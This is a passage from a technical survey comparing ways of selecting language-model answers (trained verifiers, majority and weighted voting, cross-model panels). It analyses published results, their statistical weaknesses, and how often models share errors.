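1. Generate a chain of logical steps and use a symbolic prover to confirm that each one follows from the facts and earlier steps.
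2. Change one step in a way that suits its rule. If exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true. A planted error treats the two as equivalent and concludes that the second is false.
3. Recompute the later steps as if the wrong conclusion were true, so that the rest of the solution is consistent with the error.
4. Confirm that the planted step really doesn't follow from what came before, and translate both versions into ordinary language.

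They fine-tuned process verifiers on 20,000 examples with planted errors, using a pairwise ranking loss. The verifiers scored each answer by its lowest-scoring step and chose among eight candidates on seven reasoning benchmarks. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the verifier averaged 61.5%, majority voting 54.0% and the oracle selector 80.0%. The verifier beat voting on six benchmarks and closed 29% of the gap between voting and the oracle. But an existing Qwen model adapted to mathematics scored 61.0% when choosing among the same candidates, so the planted errors may have added little beyond what other training data provided.

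The result for Llama-3.1-8B is less clear. Chi and Wang report averages of 59.1% for the verifier and 57.4% for voting, but their seven voting results average 60.9%. For the Temporal benchmark, they list the oracle selector at 60.4% and voting at 72.0%, which is impossible. If the correct figures were about 97% for the oracle and 47.5% for voting, both reported averages would be right, so the error is probably in those two figures. Without Temporal, the verifier averages 59.5% and voting 59.1%, and each scores higher on three of the six remaining benchmarks.

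The skill transferred only weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, the training raised Llama's average F1 from 4.1 to 19.2, far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got by training a different base model on human labels. Current general models may find planted errors without special training. On 100 of Chi and Wang's synthetic solutions, Gemini 3.1 identified the first wrong step 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and GPT-4o 16.0%.

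## Comparing and combining the signals on the same candidates

The results so far come from different models, problems and sample sizes, so they can't show which signal is best. If one study's verifier scores 78% and another study's confidence filter scores 84%, the second study may simply have used easier problems. A fair comparison follows four rules:

1. Every selector chooses from the same candidates.
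2. The same procedure extracts and grades every selector's answers.
3. The compute budget covers both generation and verification.
4. The uncertainty estimate is paired, meaning that it compares two selectors problem by problem instead of comparing their totals.

### How published comparisons break the rules

*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that all its methods chose from identical candidates. Majority voting ignores verifier scores, so its accuracy should be the same in the results for every verifier. But voting over answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 60.6% in the results for four verifiers and 65.8% in those for a fifth. The fifth verifier must have had different candidates or different questions, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the other four.

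*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines with a rule that accepts an answer only when every vote agrees. It takes 8 votes to match the verifier's token use if only output tokens are counted, and 19 if input tokens are included. The grading also differs, because a program reads the votes as option letters while a language model grades the verifier's free-form answers. Over three runs, 92 of the verifier's 105 certified answers were right (88%), compared with 29 of the 35 answers that eight votes agreed on (83%). If two more of those 35 had been right, voting would have had the higher accuracy.

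*ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies leave out the compute used for verification. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Nishad Singhi and colleagues that included it. In that analysis, verifiers that write critiques needed up to 8 times as much compute as majority voting to match its accuracy, and even with 128 times as much, they were only slightly more accurate.

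Few studies compare these signals on the same candidates. In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter verifier that takes as input the generator's hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. They tested it on 260 contest problems, with 32 candidates per problem from Qwen3-8B. Majority voting got 124 problems right, the new verifier got 137, and an oracle that selects a correct candidate whenever there is one got 168. Seven existing reward models got between 105 and 127, and six of them did worse than voting.

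Whether the lead of 13 problems is reliable depends on how often the two selectors disagreed, and the published totals fit both of the following cases. If the verifier alone was right on 20 problems and voting alone on 7, chance would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time. If the counts were 40 and 27, it would happen about 14% of the time.

The rule used to select an answer can also distort a comparison between signals. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* applied two rules to the same self-certainty scores on the same 256 traces and got 79.63% accuracy with rank-weighted voting but 73.85% with best-of-N. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) found a larger gap for a trained verifier, with best-of-N more than 10 points below weighted voting for the same decoding compute. Comparing a confidence-weighted vote with a verifier's best-of-N pick would therefore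 give confidence an unfair advantage.

Even when both choose from the same candidates, a verifier may beat majority voting because it is better than the generator at solving the question. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) proposes controlling for this by accepting only answers that are among the candidates and by measuring how much a verifier gains from seeing them. Among five verifiers for questions about videos, the weakest gained the most from seeing the candidates, although weak verifiers also tended to choose answers by their position in the list. With these controls, a verifier from a different model still beat voting by 7.94 points on one benchmark.

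### Two ways to combine votes and scores

Montgomery and colleagues tested a small discriminative verifier alone and combined with voting. They built it from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it with a pairwise ranking loss on math solutions from ten models. The verifier reads only the final written solution. Giving it the long reasoning that comes before the solution made every selection rule less accurate.

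One of their two hybrid rules is weighted voting, with the verifier's scores as the weights. The other is *pessimistic verification*, which averages the scores of all candidates with the same answer and subtracts a penalty for having few votes:

mean score − α · ln N / (n + 1).

N is the total number of candidates, n is the number that give this answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The answer with the highest average score wins when α = 0, and the most common answer wins when α is very large. Montgomery and colleagues used α = 0.5.

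In this made-up example, ten candidates give three different answers, and Q is correct:

| Answer | Candidates | Mean score | Highest score | Total score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | **5** | 0.40 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Q (correct) | 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | **2.80** | **0.47** |
| R | 1 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.95 | 0.37 |

Majority voting returns P, and best-of-N returns R because of a single overrated solution. Both hybrid rules return Q here, but they can disagree because pessimistic verification gives the scores more influence. If seven candidates with one answer average 0.45 and three with another average 0.85, weighted voting returns the first answer (3.15 to 2.55), but pessimistic verification returns the second (0.56 to 0.31).

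The main experiment used 32 candidates per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over 1,000 random draws of 32 from a larger pool:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Verifier, best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
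| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The verifier alone did worse than voting on all three mathematics benchmarks, but both hybrids beat voting on all four benchmarks. Most of the improvement over a single answer came from voting. On AIME 2025, voting added 14.7 points to pass@1, and pessimistic verification added another 2.5.

Those 2.5 points are less than one problem out of 30. The paper's margins of error, at most 0.6 points, account only for random variation in which 32 candidates are drawn, not for the choice of problems, which matters more with so few. The best evidence for the hybrids is that they also gained on the other benchmarks. On GPQA, pessimistic verification beat voting by 2.1 points, even though the verifier had been trained only on mathematics.

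### What verification costs

Generating 32 candidates for an AIME 2025 problem took an average of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the small verifier took another 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2% more. Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to critique all 32 candidates once each, more than 1.5 times as much as generating them. Heimdall's critiques took about 76 times as much computation as the small verifier's scores, but Heimdall is also about 21 times larger, so writing critiques accounts for only part of the difference.

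The difference in running time is even larger. On one H100 processor, generating the candidates took 24 minutes, running the small verifier took less than 2 seconds, and producing two Heimdall critiques per candidate took 57 minutes.

Heimdall, which also used pessimistic verification, began to beat the small verifier's hybrids at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem, or 22.5 minutes, with two critiques per candidate. That much compute is enough for about 34 candidates with the small verifier, but only 8 or 9 with two Heimdall critiques each. With one critique per candidate, Heimdall didn't match the hybrids at any number of candidates tested, up to 128. The threshold would be different for other models and problems. Using more compute for verification makes more sense once extra candidates stop adding new right answers.

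The paper's abstract says the hybrids beat generative verification by up to 15.3 points on AIME 2025, but this figure is misleading because it applies at 13.8 minutes. According to the paper's timings, that is only enough time to generate one candidate and critique it twice, which leaves nothing to select, so the accuracy is just pass@1. In the same time, the small verifier could choose among 16 candidates. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could choose among four, the advantage was 2.8 points.

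### Letting a low score count against an answer

In ordinary weighted voting, a candidate with a low score still adds a little to its answer's total, so many bad candidates can outvote a few good ones. Kuang and colleagues derived the best possible weights under simplified assumptions. They assume that candidates are independent once the true answer is fixed, that the generator is right with probability q, and that the other m − 1 possible answers are all equally likely. The best weight for a candidate with verifier score s is then

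w = ln [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] + ln [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

The first term is positive if the score is more common among right solutions than among wrong ones. The second term reflects how reliable the generator is on this question, and is zero if the generator does no better than a random guess among the m answers. If the verifier's scores carry no information, the first term is always zero, so every candidate has the same weight. The rule is then majority voting, provided the generator does better than guessing.

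Suppose there are five possible answers and q is 0.4, which makes the second term 0.98. If a score of 0.9 is four times as common among right solutions, the first term is 1.39 and the weight is 2.37. If a score of 0.2 is eight times as common among wrong solutions, the first term is −2.08 and the weight is −1.10, so each additional candidate with that score counts against its own answer.

A user doesn't know q for a new question, so Kuang and colleagues also tested a simpler weight, logit(s) − logit(b), where logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)). Candidates that score below the threshold b count against their answers. On MATH, the researchers chose b by trying different values on 1,000 questions with known answers. This table shows accuracy in percent on other MATH questions, with 32 candidates each, averaged over five generators:

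| Process verifier | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Weighted voting | With threshold b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

(The last row is the one with different candidates or questions.)

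The threshold gave the best average with every verifier, beating the next best rule by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Best-of-N's results depend heavily on the verifier, ranging from 4.4 points below majority voting to 6.1 points above it.

Kuang and colleagues report that the threshold method beat ordinary weighted voting with 37% of the compute on MATH and 21% on MATH-500. The savings are large because weighted voting improves very slowly at these sample sizes, so it would need many more candidates to gain a point or two.

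Estimating the full formula from data worked less well than using the simple threshold. The formula depends on how hard each question is, and with most verifiers the estimate of q was off by more than 0.2 on average. It also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, so it doesn't account for shared errors.

The threshold can carry over to new subjects. Kuang and colleagues used a different generator and verifier on questions from eleven fields, choosing the threshold in one field and testing it in the others. Average accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary weighted voting and 54.4% for majority voting. The experiment did not test whether the threshold also carries over from easy questions to much harder ones.

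### Estimating accuracy from agreement between verifiers

Weaver, the system that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built to combine weak verifiers, needs far fewer labels. It needs them for only 1% of the questions, typically 5 to 10, to estimate what share of candidates is right. Weaver uses 33 reward models and prompted judges with up to 72 billion parameters. It converts their scores to yes-or-no votes, discards the least informative verifiers, and weights the others by their estimated accuracy.

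Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. In a simplified version, each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong solutions, and the verifiers make mistakes independently. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b then agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Three verifiers form three pairs and so give three such equations, which are enough to solve for all three accuracies if each verifier is right more than half the time. For example, if A and B agree on 74% of solutions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, then A is 90% accurate, B is 80% and C is 60%.

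Shared errors can distort these estimates. If B and C make a few of the same mistakes and agree on 60% of solutions instead of 56%, the estimates become 81% for A, 89% for B and 63% for C. B now appears to be the best verifier, although A is still more accurate. Weaver fits many more pairs at once, which probably makes it more stable, but it makes the same independence assumption. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, partly, they think, because verifiers share errors on hard examples.

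The August 2026 revision of their paper reports these accuracies, in percent, with 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Ten leading reward models, equal weights | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
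| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Oracle | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver closed 82% of the gap between the first candidate and the oracle, and majority voting closed 16%. (The paper's text gives Weaver's lead over voting as 12.3, 13.5 or 15.5 points in different places, but the table supports 15.5.) An unweighted average of ten leading reward models did worse than voting, so the weights matter.

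Part of Weaver's advantage may come from its judges solving the questions themselves instead of selecting among the candidates, since some of them may be better than Llama 3.3 70B at answering the questions. Weaver can also need more labels than it seems to, because one variant the researchers explored groups questions by the observed ratio of right to wrong candidates, which a user can't calculate without an answer key.

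Running all the verifiers takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a total of 35.35 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per question for 100 candidates. They therefore trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores, which reduced the total to 1.01 × 10¹⁸. They describe this as a 99.97% reduction, but the two totals differ by only 97%. Both figures can be right if the totals include the compute for generating the candidates, which the small model doesn't reduce. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, but the researchers tested it on only the 20% of questions they hadn't used for training, which is about 40 questions for GPQA Diamond.

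### When a verifier makes the vote worse

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, studied what happens when a verifier's verdict replaces one vote in a panel of seven samples. Each sample counts as a right or wrong vote according to the answer key, so this is a diagnostic test that nobody could use on new questions. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the panel is split four to three. The verifier can then correct a panel with three right votes or spoil one with four. The average change in accuracy on these close votes is

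(4/7) · [p₃a₃ − p₄(1 − a₄)].

Here p₃ and p₄ are the shares of close votes with three and four right votes, and a₃ and a₄ are the verifier's accuracies on them. The factor 4/7 is the chance that the replaced vote came from the winning side. A verifier that is equally accurate in both cases helps only if its accuracy is higher than p₄, the share of close votes that were already right.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered hard MATH-500 problems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, served as the verifier. Accuracy on close votes rose by 24.2 points, but only 59 of the 570 votes were close, so the overall gain was about 2.5 points.

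When the models swapped roles, accuracy on close votes fell by 11.2 points. DeepSeek's panels were already right on 38 of the 51 close votes, or 75%, while GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on close votes were right only 55% of the time. By the rule above, even a verifier with 70% accuracy would have lowered accuracy on these votes.

The harm nearly disappeared when the verifier added its own answer to an ordinary vote instead of giving a verdict. Swapping the roles then lowered accuracy on contested questions by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. A weak verifier's wrong answer rarely wins because often no sample gave it, whereas a wrong verdict counts directly against the right answer. The stronger verifier still raised accuracy on these questions by 15.0 points.

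Shu suggests that these results might explain the negative weights in Kuang and colleagues' work, which Shu interprets as votes against the verifier. But those weights go to candidates that the verifier scores low, so the negative weights are consistent with its scores.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that weighted voting can also keep returning a wrong answer even when the verifier's scores are exact and the number of samples is unlimited. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.10 and a score of 1, while a wrong answer that deserves half credit has a probability of 0.30 and a score of 0.5. As the number of samples grows, their average contributions to the weighted vote approach 0.10 and 0.15, so the wrong answer wins. Best-of-N would return the right answer as soon as one sample contained it.

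The example depends on the verifier giving wrong answers partial credit. If every wrong answer scored zero and votes were weighted in proportion to their scores, the wrong answers would not count. But real verifiers usually score wrong answers above zero, so the problem can occur in practice.

Di and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can get worse with more samples when the scores are inexact. Their alternative discards any answer that makes up less than a set fraction of the samples, then returns the remaining answer with the highest average score. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, best-of-N scored 83.6% and majority voting 86.4%. The new method scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the cutoff. The best cutoff, 1.5%, solved only five more problems than voting. It requires an answer to appear in at least 8 of the 500 samples,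 so the method would discard a correct answer that appeared five times.

### All three signals on one pool

Few studies test confidence, voting and a trained verifier on the same candidates. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) does, with 32 candidates per question. It includes only questions with at least one right and one wrong candidate, so a perfect selector would score 100%. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, voting was right 75.3% of the time and the candidate with the highest log-probability 75.7%. The trained verifier was right 96.9% of the time, which closes 87% of the gap between voting and a perfect score. Countdown favors a verifier because checking a solution takes only a few sums. On GSM8K, log-probability did much worse than voting, scoring 63.1% against voting's 75.4%.

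Smirnov and colleagues compared more methods and counted the compute for each. On mathematics, the best results came from beam search, which used a process verifier's scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. This changes the candidates themselves, so the study doesn't show how well the verifier selects from a shared pool. On programming, the process verifier wasn't consistently better than confidence scores, perhaps because it was trained mainly on mathematics.

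Most evidence about how the three signals compare is therefore indirect. The methods in each row of this table used the same candidates, but the rows aren't comparable with each other. All figures are percentages.

| Study and problems | Majority voting | Confidence, best-of-N | Verifier alone | Verifier with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Countdown | 75.3 | 75.7 | 96.9 | not tested |
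| Montgomery and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 66.6 | not tested | 60.8 | 69.1 |
| Montgomery and colleagues, GPQA | 63.5 | not tested | 63.9 | 65.6 |
| Kuang and colleagues, MATH with Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | not tested | 61.8 | 63.3 |
| Yu and colleagues, 260 contest problems | 47.7 | not tested | 52.7 | not tested |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, four benchmarks | 72.2 | not tested | 87.7 (33 verifiers) | not tested |

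Combining a verifier with votes beat both voting alone and the verifier alone in all three rows that include the combination. The table leaves out confidence-weighted votes and filters such as DeepConf. Those methods do better than picking the single most confident candidate, but none of these studies compares them with a trained verifier.

In the Countdown and GSM8K experiments, the verifier's advantage came entirely from questions where right answers were in the minority. Where they were in the majority, voting was almost always right, and on GSM8K the verifier did slightly worse.

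## Agreement between different models and the errors they share

If most of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, drawing more of them won't help, but a different model might not make that mistake. All the samples from one model come from the same training, so a misconception it has learned can turn up in every one of them. Ding's audit of student runs, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that on 28% of the GPQA Diamond questions, every student who put the question to GPT-4.1, each with their own prompt, got a confident wrong answer, with at least 80% agreement and at most 30% of samples right. (On average, two or three students ran each question.)

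A separately trained model is less likely than a second sample from the same model to make the same mistakes, so its agreement can be stronger evidence. *Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how much two models' mistakes fall on the same questions. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If each model is wrong on a fraction e of questions, the chance that the second is wrong rises from e to e + ρ(1 − e) when the first is wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an average ρ of 0.68 between samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different companies, so separate training removes only part of the overlap. With an error rate of 30%, when one answer is wrong, a second sample from the same model would also be wrong 78% of the time, and a different company's model would be wrong 63% of the time.

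### A panel that solves the problem itself

Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 candidates for each problem in seven benchmarks. Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, then solved each problem once, without access to the candidates or to each other's work. A candidate got one point for each of these models that reached the same final answer, and the candidate with the most points won. Ties went to the answer that was more common among the 12. (Liu counts Qwen as a fourth panel member, but here it affects only the ties.) Qwen also scored its own candidates from 0 to 10, and on four benchmarks four trained verifiers chose from the same candidates. These are the accuracies in percent:

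| Benchmark (problems) | Majority voting | Self-scoring | Best trained verifier | Panel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4 | 62.2 | not tested | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 96.7 | 95.9 | not tested | 97.2 | 97.9 |
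| GPQA Diamond (198) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8 | 43.9 | not tested | 46.2 | 48.9 |

On AIME 2024, the panel picked a correct candidate for all 17 problems that had one, and voting did so for 11. Six wins and no losses would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. Liu reports 0.1%, but from a resampling method that is too optimistic with so few problems. The result on OlympiadBench is better evidence because it covers 674 olympiad-level problems. The panel closed 53% of the gap between voting and the oracle on that benchmark. The gain on GPQA is only five questions.

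All four trained verifiers specialized in mathematics. On MATH-500, the panel beat the best of them, the outcome reward model AceMath-72B, by five problems, which could be chance. The two tied on AIME 2024. On GPQA's science questions, all four verifiers did worse than plain voting, scoring between 26.8% and 32.3%. That comparison is mostly evidence that mathematics verifiers transfer badly to science. A verifier trained on science questions would be a harder test for the panel.

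The GPQA scores are also suspiciously low. In experiments by Komiyama and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 72.0% with single samples. Liu describes grading by option letter, but the wrong answers the paper discusses are quantities and phrases, such as 1,900 kJ/mol. The models may have answered without seeing the options, in which case the grading program could have rejected some correct answers.

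The panel takes a lot of compute because three large models each have to write a full solution. Liu reduced the compute for a four-model panel by asking two models first and calling the other two only if the first two disagreed. This matched the full panel's answers with an average of 2.2 solutions per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that takes even less compute. A second model processes the first model's answer in one pass, without solving the problem, and the score is how improbable that answer is under the second model's token probabilities.

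Liu also tested the panel on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, counting two programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on about 25 test inputs. All four models' programs agreed on 147 problems, and the chosen program passed the benchmark's tests on 95.2% of these. It passed on 9 of the other 17. Overall, the panel's choice was right on 90.9% of problems, compared with 93.3% for its best member alone.

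### Agreement or added ability

Like Weaver's judges, the panel members may be better than the generator at solving the problems, in which case one of them could pick out Qwen's correct candidates without the others having to agree. This probably accounts for much of the gain on AIME 2024. When the four models answered directly, their vote was right on 21 of the 30 problems, although only 17 had a correct answer among Qwen's 12 candidates. So the panel solved at least four problems that Qwen had got wrong in all 12 attempts. Taking either Claude or Kimi out of the panel lowered its score to 15 problems, while taking out either Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 23.

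Liu tried to separate the two effects by comparing panels whose members were equally accurate on average. One kind of panel consisted of two to four samples from a single model, with results averaged over the four models. The other consisted of one sample from each of the same number of different models. On AIME 2024, the panels of different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, where the four models were about equally strong, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

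Matching the average doesn't fully remove the effect of differences in ability. Suppose two strong models always solve the same 80% of problems, and two weaker ones solve only 20%, all of which the strong ones also solve. Resampling each model separately gives an average of 50%. A panel of all four gets 80% if the weak models' wrong answers are scattered, because the two strong models outvote them. The panel is 30 points better than the average but no better than either strong model alone. This may be what happened on AIME 2024, and Liu acknowledges that the vote doesn't beat the strongest member when abilities are very unequal. The near-zero gains on the other two benchmarks are therefore a better guide to what agreement adds among models of similar ability.

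The panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is strongest, but including weak models has a drawback. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) studied systems in which one model merges several answers into a new one. It found that mixing models made the answers being merged more varied but could lower their quality, and that merging repeated samples from one good model worked surprisingly well.

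Agreement between models was also a worse guide to which answers to trust than agreement among samples from one model. In the matched test on AIME 2024, its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 lower. Separate training helped the panel pick more right answers, but it didn't make the size of the majority a better indicator of whether an answer was right.

### The chance of a unanimous mistake

Liu calls the rate at which all the models give the same wrong answer the *shared-error floor* and gives a formula for it. The inputs are the number of models M, their average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ and a shared-misconception rate s. The last is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the one wrong answer that also attracts the others. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the floor is

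s^M × the product of [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j) for j = 0, 1, …, M − 1.

The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they then all choose the shared wrong answer. The formula assumes that question difficulty follows a beta distribution and that this variation in difficulty produces the correlation.

With three models, an accuracy of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.3 and a misconception rate of 0.5, k is 2.33. The first model is wrong on 30% of questions, the second is wrong on 51% of those, and the third is wrong on 62% of the questions both others get wrong. Multiplying these three factors shows that all three models are wrong on 9.5% of questions. Multiplying again by 0.5³ gives a floor of about 1.2%, compared with 0.3% if the errors were independent.

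With five such models the formula gives 0.15%, so larger panels look very safe. But the formula assumes the misconception is equally attractive on every question. Suppose instead that half of the questions have a misconception shared by every model that goes wrong, and the other half have none. The average s is still 0.5, but the floor is 4.8% with three models and 2.5% with five.

The simple formula failed on some benchmarks. It predicted a floor of 0.5% for OlympiadBench, where the measured floor was 4.0%, and a floor of 41% for MMLU-Pro, where the measured floor was 14.3%. Liu therefore replaced s with the measured shares of several popular wrong answers, which gave the predictions in this table. All figures are percentages for the four-model panel answering directly.

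| Benchmark | Measured floor | Predicted floor | Problems with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 1.1 | 33.3 | 100 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 1.6 | 20.0 | 100 |
| MATH-500 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 85.0 | 99.5 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 1.0 | 93.5 | 98.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0 | 2.2 | 53.4 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.0 | 3.0 | 13.1 | 76.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3 | 15.5 | 48.0 | 70.2 |

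OlympiadBench has a higher floor than GPQA, so Liu's conclusion that the floor is near zero in mathematics and higher in science is too simple. The zeros for the AIME come from 60 problems, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

Unanimous answers can be unreliable even when the floor is low. On GPQA, the panel was unanimous on only 26 questions, and six of those answers counted as wrong, which is 3% of all questions but 23% of the unanimous ones. Liu checked the six and found that two were correct answers the grading program hadn't recognized. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram.

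The formula can't give a floor for questions whose answers nobody can check, because measuring accuracy and error correlation requires known answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred labeled problems from the same field are enough to measure both. The shares of popular wrong answers carried over from one benchmark to another, but accuracy and error correlation have to be measured in the new field.

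### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Shared errors were much more common in a test of legal knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%.

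The 87% is probably the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, chance alone would produce a high share. It is always 100% when only one model fails, and it averages 67% when two models fail and pick at random among three wrong options.

Whether majority voting helps depends on whether the user knows which model is best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. The average model was right 74.6% of the time, so the vote gained almost 10 points over a model chosen at random, and it beat 11 of the 15 models. It lost to the best model, but a user can identify that model only by testing them all on questions with known answers.

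They also conclude that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. But 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is not evidence for that conclusion.

### Shared errors across companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber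 and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies alone.

Ding found that GPT-4.1 often chose the same wrong answers as three Claude models on a set of 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed the same 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. That is 71%, compared with the 38% expected from each model's preference for certain option letters. The rate was 67% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50% with Claude Opus 4.7, though the Opus result could be chance.

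Some of these shared errors come from mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its score rises. If 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, they account for 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but 25% for a model that scores 92%. This could explain part of the rise in shared errors among strong models.

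AI judges, which evaluate other models' answers, also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges had to pick the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for this task. Among six frontier judges, the average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between judges from the same company. The second figure comes from only three Gemini models, but in Liu's data, Qwen models of different sizes also had less correlated errors than models from different companies on three of five benchmarks.

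The loss is often expressed as the effective number of independent judges, M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), where M is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each, and found a correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When there are only two responses to choose from, judges that are wrong always agree, so s in Liu's formula is 1. For three judges with 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56, the formula predicts that all three will be wrong on 3.5% of comparisons, compared with 0.05% if their errors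 were independent.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) got a similar result with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. However, the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

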